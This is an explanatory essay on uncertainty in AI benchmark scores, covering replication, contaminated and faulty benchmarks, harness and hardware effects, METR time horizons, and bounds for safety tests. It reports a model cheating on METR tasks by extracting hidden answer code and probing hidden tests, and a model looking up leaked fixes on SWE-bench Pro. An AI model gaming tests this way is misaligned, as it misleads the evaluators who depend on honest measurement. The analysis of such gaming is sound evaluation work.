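Without a listed bank, the evaluator has to build a second set of items and compare the scores. Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. With 10,000 photographs the standard error is about half a point, so chance can't explain the drop.

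The models ranked almost the same on the new photographs as on the old ones, and those that did best on the old images tended to lose slightly less accuracy than the others. If years of competition had tuned the models to the old test images, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most, changing the ranking. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder.

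In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the fall to how Recht's team had matched new photographs to old ones. Recht's team had asked paid workers whether each photograph fitted its label, then chosen new photographs that workers accepted about as often as the originals. But only about ten workers judged each photograph, so the observed acceptance rate was a noisy measure of how clearly the photograph fitted its label.

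Suppose, for example, that workers accept a clear photograph 90% of the time and an unclear one 50% of the time, and that 80% of the photographs in the original collection are clear but only 40% of the new candidates are. Among photographs that exactly seven of ten workers accepted, about 66% are clear in the original collection but only 25% are clear among the candidates, because the candidates include more unclear photographs that reached seven acceptances by chance. The new group is therefore harder even though both groups have the same acceptance rate.

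After correcting for this effect, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained. Collecting ten times as many photographs by the same method would have reproduced the full fall with a smaller standard error, whereas asking more workers about each photograph would have reduced the bias.

A replication can therefore show that two procedures produce different tests, but not which test is at fault; in this case, the selection artefact was in the replication.

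### Leaked answers

New items can also expose contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data or the model finds them during the test. Rerunning the old items doesn't reveal contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer will usually give it again.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI described SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Both benchmarks use real changes to public software projects, so the original fix for a task is often available online or in the project's version history.

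Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, later tested how much this affects SWE-bench Pro. It examined transcripts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max and concluded that the model had looked up the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful attempts. Cursor then sealed off the projects' history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again.

| Model | Original score | Score with the answers sealed off | Fall |
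|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The fixes Opus looked up account for about 55 points of its original score, but blocking access to them lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fixes, so the share of leaked answers is a poor measure of the size of the bias.

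The bias also did not cancel out when the models were compared, as a shared difficulty would have. Opus's lead grew from 12.4 points before the change to 19.0 after it. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, although this one made its own model look worse. The fall in scores may overstate the effect of leaks, since programmers can normally consult documentation online. It may also understate the effect, because cutting off the internet does not remove answers that a model memorised in training.

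### Faulty items and graders

A benchmark can also be wrong about which answers are right. Suppose the grader rejects a share $a$ of correct answers and accepts a share $b$ of incorrect ones. A model with true accuracy $\theta$ then has an expected score of

$$\theta(1-a) + (1-\theta)b.$$

With $a$ at 5% and $b$ at 10%, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 78%, and one with a true accuracy of 50% scores 52.5%. The measured gap between them is 25.5 points instead of 30, so using the same grader for both models doesn't remove the bias from the comparison. A perfect model would score 95%, which readers could easily mistake for a limit on what models can do.

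OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Verified also covered this problem. The blog Useful Machines reports that OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Those make up 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because models are more likely to fail a task that has a faulty test. An audit of failures is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, since models pass those.

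OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents with access to each project then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task.

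OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, the true share could be higher.

The faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject working solutions. Others barely check the requested feature, so they accept incomplete ones. The engineers identified weak checking as the most common problem and found it in 9.4% of all tasks, but the agents and the researcher found it in only 4.1%. Because they disagree so much about the faults, nobody can correct the published scores by subtracting a known bias.

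A model that passes 585 of the 731 tasks scores 80%, and the usual interval is 2.9 points either side. If the engineers are right that 249 tasks are broken, the model's score on the other 482 could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. Anyone with the task-by-task results can calculate the exact score on those 482, which is a good reason for developers to publish the results.

Faulty tests and leaked solutions can also combine. If a test requires a detail that the problem doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the original fix will pass where one that solves the problem in its own way will fail.

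Mathematics benchmarks can contain many errors, even though a problem usually has one right answer. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, which expert mathematicians had written and checked, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The revised benchmark has 338 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Some corrections changed the wording of problems and others changed the marking, so the 42% is not the share of answers that were wrong.

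Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities. To measure how much of the increase comes from the corrections, an evaluator would have to score the same models on both versions.

An audit does not need to cover every item. If an expert checks 60 randomly chosen items and finds no faults, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the expert would find faults in fewer than about 5% of a large benchmark's items. The sample should include items that models passed as well as ones they failed.

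### The harness and the computer

A model can score very differently in different harnesses even when every item is perfect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

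The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. The rows show how much reasoning the model was set to do.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
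|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, their scores differ by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Extra reasoning effort hardly changes the score with the Provider Adapter but can add tens of points with the Standard harness, so a researcher's conclusion about reasoning would depend on which harness they used.

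ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies' models, and the Provider Adapter a test of what a model can do with the tools its developer intended. Comparing scores across the two can mislead. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

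OpenAI had already shown in July 2026 that the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was sensitive to these features. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, and 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and long histories were condensed. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its explanation is plausible. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn.

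An agent's score can also depend on the computer it works on, even when the harness stays the same. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), researchers ran a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended allowance, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

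Fewer crashes explain only part of this. Tripling the allowance reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but barely changed the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap then reduced errors by only another 1.6 percentage points but raised the score by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent use previously impossible methods. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of software libraries, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

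The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Giving the agent five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each.

Anthropic calls this infrastructure noise, but within one laboratory a memory limit can stay the same on every run. It is then a bias that rerunning the benchmark cannot reveal. Anthropic observes that simple intervals already span 1 to 2 points and that the effect of resources adds to this. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so an interval that narrow would have to be calculated from thousands of repeated attempts and could describe accuracy only on those tasks. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points on coding leaderboards until they know that the set-ups match.

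### Why answers can change at temperature 0

Rounding is part of the reason a model's answers can vary even at temperature 0. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010.

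Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) disputes many engineers' assumption that the order changes at random because thousands of parallel calculations finish at unpredictable times. Repeating one large matrix multiplication on a graphics processor gives identical results every time, and the calculations that produce a language model's next token normally avoid operations whose order depends on timing.

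The main cause, in this account, is batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software splits up long sums. A different split changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the rounding. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

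The researchers sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" while 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the software with a version whose order of addition doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacement was slower in a separate test, taking 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

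Batch size has a definite cause, the number of other people using the server, but users can't see it. Server load is like the push that spins the wheel in the method of arbitrary functions. If it varies irregularly between runs, an evaluator can reasonably treat its effect as random and include it by rerunning the benchmark, as Bjarnason and colleagues did with their coding agents. An evaluator who does every rerun during the same quiet hour may see much less variation, because the load hardly changes.

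Differences between hosts don't average out in this way. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 questions about compass directions through two providers, Microsoft and OpenAI. They ran the test 90 times with each provider, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%, a small gap but larger than the variation between runs would readily explain (p = 0.013). Another thousand runs with one provider would have measured its average very precisely, but would not have shown that the other provider's average was different.

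When Blackwell and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own computer with a fixed seed, it gave identical answers on every run. They attributed this to the lack of distributed processing. Batch size could also explain it, because no other users were sending requests to that computer.

### What each check can find

The table compares the three checks, assuming that a rerun keeps the items, the grader and the set-up the same.

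| Source of error | Rerunning | Replicating | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server load | Yes, if the load changes between runs | Yes, but mixed with other differences | Only with access to the serving software |
| Selection of items | No | Yes, if the new items come from the target population | Partly, from records of how the authors chose the items |
| Leaked answers | No | Yes, with new items of equal difficulty | Yes if a transcript shows the model looking up an answer, but memorised answers are harder to recognise |
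| Faulty items or graders | No | Not if the new test uses the same answer key or grader | Yes, if the auditor can recognise a right answer |
| Harness or computing resources | No | Yes, if another team uses its own set-up | Partly, from logs of crashes and lost context |

A replication that changes everything at once can reveal a discrepancy but not its cause. Changing one condition at a time, as Anthropic did when it varied only the resource limits, is slower but helps identify the cause. However, evaluators will only think to test conditions they already suspect.

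## Reporting fixed errors beside the interval

An audit or replication can show that something may have shifted a score without showing by how much. The evaluator then has to report an error that is fixed but unknown. They can give the error a probability distribution and include it in the interval, or leave it out of the interval and state its smallest and largest possible values.

Take the model that answered 400 of 500 items correctly. Suppose reviewers of similar tests have never found more than 5% of the answer keys to be wrong. Then up to 25 of the 500 keys may be wrong, but nobody knows which ones, or whether correcting them would raise or lower the score.

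### Giving the error a distribution

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard procedure for this, set out in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which the International Organization for Standardization published in 1993 with several other bodies. The GUM distinguishes two ways of evaluating an uncertainty. A Type A evaluation analyses repeated observations statistically. A Type B evaluation uses other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar instruments. Both produce a standard deviation, and the GUM treats the two types alike when combining them.

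The 1.8-point standard error in the example is a Type A evaluation, if we accept the items as repeated observations. The doubt about the keys needs a Type B evaluation, because the evaluator has no data on errors in this particular benchmark. The keys could shift the score by up to 5 points in either direction. If the evaluator has no reason to prefer any value in that range, the GUM's usual choice is a uniform distribution, which has a standard deviation of the half-width divided by √3, or 2.9 points here. Assuming that the two errors are independent, their variances add:

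$$\sqrt{1.8^2 + 2.9^2} \approx 3.4.$$

Going 1.96 of these combined standard deviations either side of 80% gives a range from about 73% to 87%. (The sum of a uniform and a normal error doesn't quite follow the normal curve. An exact calculation gives 73.7% to 86.3%.)

This range means that, given what the evaluator believes about the keys and the items, there is about a 95% probability that the model's accuracy on similar items with correct keys lies between 73% and 87%. The probability is a degree of belief, in de Finetti's sense, rather than a success rate over repetitions, because every repetition with these keys would contain the same errors. If the effects of the wrong keys cancelled out, intervals this wide would contain the true accuracy more than 99.9% of the time. If the wrong keys shifted the score by the full 5 points, coverage would be about 82%, and only about 20% for the usual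 interval of 3.5 points either side.

### Keeping statistical and systematic errors apart

Particle physicists often report the two errors side by side. In their notation the score would be 80.0 ± 1.8 (statistical) ± 2.9 (systematic). More items would reduce the statistical error but not the systematic error, which only better answer keys would reduce. The notation also helps readers compare two models marked with the same keys, since part of the systematic error may cancel out in the difference between their scores.

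Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, applies this practice to AI evaluations in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*. He presents the article as an extension of Miller's paper, which covers only statistical errors. He advises researchers to look for conditions that should not affect the result and vary them. If the result changes, they can report the change as a separate uncertainty or restrict the conclusion to the conditions tested. For several independent conditions, he suggests combining the changes by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, much as the GUM does.

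His own example is an experiment on whether a small Llama model plays poker differently depending on its opponent's name. He gave the model the same hand 400 times for each name, and 1,000 times with no name. With one male and one female name, the results suggested the model was sexist. With ten names, the differences seemed to depend on the particular name rather than the opponent's sex. When he raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, different names stood out, some in the opposite direction. Testing ten names at two temperatures will produce some differences by chance, so the last change may be partly noise. But more runs with the original two names would only have made him more confident in his first conclusion.

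Seryakov calls the evaluation of systematic errors "an art", with no mathematical foundation. The GUM's procedure shows that the arithmetic can be routine, but deciding which conditions to vary and how large an untested error might be requires judgement.

### Giving only bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to avoid that judgement about size. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people a question, 800 answer, and 480 of those say yes. Researchers usually assume that the missing 200 resemble the rest and report 60%. Manski starts with no assumption about them. The share is 48% if all 200 would have said no and 68% if all would have said yes, so the true share must lie between these bounds. An analyst can then add assumptions one at a time, and readers can see how much each one narrows the range. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing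 credibility.

In the benchmark example, if the model received undeserved credit on all 25 items with wrong keys, its correct score would be 375 out of 500, or 75%. If it was wrongly denied credit on all 25, its correct score would be 425 out of 500, or 85%. So if no more than 25 keys are wrong, the model's correctly marked score on these 500 items lies between 75% and 85%. The bounds don't indicate that any value in this range is more probable than another.

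Knowing which 25 items are doubtful would halve the range. If the model got credit on 20 of them, its correct score must be between 380 and 405 out of 500 (76% to 81%).

The bounds of 75% and 85% apply only to the 500 items, not to other items like them. To include sampling error, the evaluator can calculate ordinary 95% intervals around 75% and 85% and report the range from the lower end of the first to the upper end of the second, about 71% to 88%. This range contains the 95% interval around the correct score, wherever that score falls between the bounds, so it has at least 95% coverage.

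| Statement about the 400-of-500 result | Range | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual 95% interval | 76.5% to 83.5% | The items are independent draws, and every key is right |
| Bounds on the score | 75% to 85% | At most 25 keys are wrong |
| Bounds with sampling error | 71% to 88% | Independent draws, and at most 25 wrong keys |
| Combined, uniform distribution | 73% to 87% | The same, and every shift from −5 to +5 points is equally plausible |
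| Combined, separate key errors | 76% to 84% | Independent draws, and exactly 25 wrong keys, each as likely to have raised the score by one item as to have lowered it, independently of the others |

### Whether to combine the errors

The last two rows show the main objection to combining. They describe the same 25 keys, but one range is 14 points wide and the other is 8. The uniform distribution gives large shifts a substantial probability, as if one cause might have corrupted many keys in the same direction. The final row is calculated as if the errors were separate and mostly cancelled out. The data don't favour either assumption, and a reader who sees only the final range can't tell which one the evaluator made.

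Combining the fixed error with the sampling error can also produce a range that contradicts the evaluator's premises. With 50,000 items and up to 5% wrong keys, the sampling error almost disappears, and multiplying by the usual 1.96 gives a range from 74.3% to 85.7%. This is wider than the bounds of 75% to 85% because the 1.96 multiplier applies to a normal distribution, not a uniform one.

People who prefer a single combined interval can reply that bounds give the extremes too much prominence. A correct score of 75% requires all 25 keys to be wrong and all 25 errors to have favoured the model. The problem grows with the number of errors. Five independent errors of up to 3 points each could add up to 15 points either side, but if each follows a uniform distribution, the combined 95% range is about 7.6 points either side. Someone choosing a model still has to judge how likely the possible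 errors are, and will probably do it less carefully than the evaluator could have. The limit of 25 wrong keys may also be a guess, and calling it a bound can make it look more certain than it is.

Collecting data is often better. Suppose an expert rechecks 100 of the 500 items, chosen at random, and changes four marks, three from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The estimated correction is −2 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The evaluator can apply this correction, as the GUM recommends for known biases, and report 78% with a combined standard error of 2.6 points, or a range from 73% to 83%. The uncertainty about the keys now has a Type A evaluation, and the interval's coverage doesn't depend on anyone's choice of distribution.

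Without such data, reporting the fixed error separately seems safer. Readers can still combine the two figures themselves, but they would need to know the evaluator's method to separate a combined one.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizons contain both kinds of error, and METR and its critics have estimated the size of many of these errors. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range in length from about a second to more than 20 hours.

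For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. In the notation of a March 2026 note by METR, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon:

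$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A curve with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6. It predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so the 48-hour prediction comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

Many tasks are variants of one another, and METR groups them into about 80 families. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

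### What METR's bootstrap repeats

To calculate an interval, METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts within each chosen task. It fits the curve to the redrawn data, repeats the process many times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the horizons.

Drawing families represents the other kinds of work METR could have chosen, and drawing tasks represents other examples of the same kind. Both are part of question variance. Drawing attempts represents answer variance. A deterministic model has no answer variance, but its interval would still have a width because families and tasks are also drawn.

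Much of the variation lies between tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's horizon at the time was 2 hours and 17 minutes. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every two-hour task.

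METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268. In January 2026 METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. The new estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a much wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures to constrain the upper end.

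A bootstrap over families assumes that the families were sampled from a larger population, but METR didn't sample them from a list. It acknowledges that it changed the suite without rigid selection criteria, and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define a horizon only relative to a stated distribution of tasks.

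The change of suite gave a partial test of the intervals. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the larger suite. Its announcement lists both the old and new figures for seven of them, and for six of those the new estimate lay inside the old interval. The exception was a version of GPT-4, whose horizon fell from 8.5 minutes (interval 4.0 to 16.1) to 3.6 minutes. The test was easy because most of the tasks were in both suites.

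### Errors outside METR's interval

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had included a regularization term (a penalty on steep slopes) that made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for strong models, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. (The interval for Opus 4.5 above predates the correction.) The bootstrap couldn't have revealed the mistake, because every redrawn dataset was fitted with the same software.

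In the note that explained the correction, METR also tried other reasonable ways to do the analysis, with some surprising results. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few real failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the horizon falls, even though the model's record has improved.

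The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of 4. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have human times, and the rest rely on guesses. To see how much this matters, the note's author added noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about a third, though he couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

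*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (November 2026), separates independent errors in the human times from systematic ones. Including the independent errors widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The systematic error matters more because independent errors partly cancel over 228 tasks, as in the last row of the table for the 25 answer keys, while errors in the same direction do not.

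| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Does METR's interval include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of families and tasks, and luck in the attempts | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Regularization mistake | Recent values too high; the fix cut them by up to 20% | No, but METR has corrected it |
| Shape of the curve | Alternatives lower recent values by up to 35% | No |
| Using only the private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others | No |
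| Noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, but very uncertain | No |
| Human times all too long or all too short | Up to a factor of 2.3 either way in the case tested | No |

METR found that most reasonable alternatives stayed inside the published intervals. That is reassuring about the current figures, but the alternatives fit only because the intervals are so wide. Adding tasks would narrow the intervals without making the human times more accurate. The alternatives in the table also mostly lower the 50% horizon, so it would be misleading to treat them as symmetrical errors around the published estimate.

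The growth trend is less sensitive, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the line on METR's logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length could still change the slope, for example if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. The slope also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the larger suite and 165 days on the original.

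### How cheating changed one horizon

A scoring decision affected the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than anything in the bootstrap did. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained.

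| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

If we want to know how the model would have done without cheating, its legitimate results on the tasks where it cheated are missing, like the answers of the 200 people in Manski's survey. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting every one as a success gives 270 hours. These bounds are rough because extra successes on short tasks can lower the horizon estimated from METR's curve. Discarding the attempts assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated resemble the others. That is doubtful here, because discarding them left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks.

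Averaging the three figures would make little sense, because choosing between them is partly a choice of what to measure. Someone who wants to know how often the model completes work acceptably should count cheating as failure. METR considered none of the figures robust. It instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which are Type B evidence in the GUM's terms, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

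The task suite was already close to the limit of what it could measure. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

### Whether the intervals can separate models

Critics often complain that METR's intervals are too wide to distinguish one model from the next. In the January 2026 figures, Opus 4.5's interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes and GPT-5's from 117 to 480, so they overlap for most of their length. Lee argues that the apparent acceleration in the trend in early 2026 could therefore be a statistical artefact.

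In a METR note on common misreadings, one of the original paper's main authors replies that the error bars for comparisons between models are somewhat smaller because the models' results are correlated. All the models attempt the same tasks, so much of the error from choosing those tasks cancels in the ratio of two horizons, as it does in a paired comparison of scores.

Suppose, for example, that two models' horizon estimates each have an interval that extends a factor of 2 in both directions. If their errors were independent, the interval for the ratio of the horizons would extend a factor of 2.7 each way. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would extend a factor of about 1.5. A model with twice the estimated horizon of the other would then be clearly ahead if the errors were correlated, but not if they were independent.

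The reply answers only part of the complaint, because METR calculates each model's bootstrap separately, so its published intervals don't show how much of the error two models share. Redrawing the same families and tasks for both models, and recording the ratio of their horizons each time, would show this. The note's author sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

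### Task difficulty and the 80% horizon

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model, and METR's curve has no separate term for this. Suppose a model solves half of the one-hour tasks 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. It would succeed 80% of the time on a one-hour task of average difficulty, meaning one whose log-odds of success are midway between those of the two groups, but only 70% of the time on a one-hour task chosen at random. One hour is therefore the model's 80% horizon for a typical task, but its 80% horizon for a random task is shorter. The two definitions agree at 50%, because the easier and harder tasks balance.

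*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, estimated a difficulty for each task and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis estimated 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one.

METR staff replied that their curve is closer to the random-task definition than the critic had assumed. They fit it to all the tasks at each length, easy and hard, so differences in difficulty already make it shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon. The critic agreed that it was wrong to say METR measured the typical task, but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that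 the critic's model treated errors in the guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian later fitted a statistical model with separate difficulties for tasks and task families to results from 26 AI models. It predicted held-out results better than a logistic curve with a common slope. They also found that difficulty for AI models hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart.

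The dispute over 80% horizons seems mainly about what the number should mean and how far to trust the task lengths. Neither METR's bootstrap nor running more attempts can settle it.

### What the tasks stand for

Some critics object to what the benchmark measures. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small and biased sample of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI, and concludes that horizons on real research work are much shorter and growing more slowly. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks. These gaps are far larger than the published intervals, which describe only other tasks like those in the suite.

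METR changed the suite again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks should help determine the upper end of the curve. Open-ended tasks bring the suite closer to real work, but people have to judge the results, and their judgments are another possible source of fixed error.

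### A sentence for reporting a score

A reader can interpret a score properly only with the target quantity, what varied in the analysis, what stayed fixed, the interval, and the known biases with some indication of their size. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to this, since it gives a separate horizon for each treatment of cheating and explains why none is reliable. Most benchmark results need far less space. For the model that scored 400 out of 500, one sentence is enough:

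> The model answered 400 of 500 items correctly (80%). We estimate its accuracy on further items written by the same procedure at 76.5% to 83.5% (95% confidence interval). This interval accounts for the choice of items, but not for the prompt, harness and grader, which we kept the same. It also doesn't account for wrong answer keys. Up to 25 of the keys may be wrong, so the correct score on these 500 items could be anywhere between 75% and 85%.

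## Intervals for safety evaluations

Safety evaluations often count events that should almost never happen, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a nerve agent. If a test finds no failures, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could still fail outside the test. Developers therefore need another way to calculate how often that might happen.

### No failures in 300 trials

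Suppose a tester draws 300 harmful requests at random from a very large collection, and a model refuses them all. If the model would comply with a share $p$ of the whole collection, the probability of 300 refusals is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a share of 2%, that probability is only 0.2%, so a clean result would be very surprising. At 0.5% it is 22%, so a clean result would be unremarkable. The 95% upper limit is the share at which the probability is exactly 5%:

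$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The upper limit is therefore about 1%. If the true share of failures were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no failures. For any large number $n$ of trials without a failure, the limit is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The true share of harmful answers may be far below 1%, or zero, but the test can't confirm that. If users sent a million requests like those in the collection, a 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 harmful answers. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a harmful answer.

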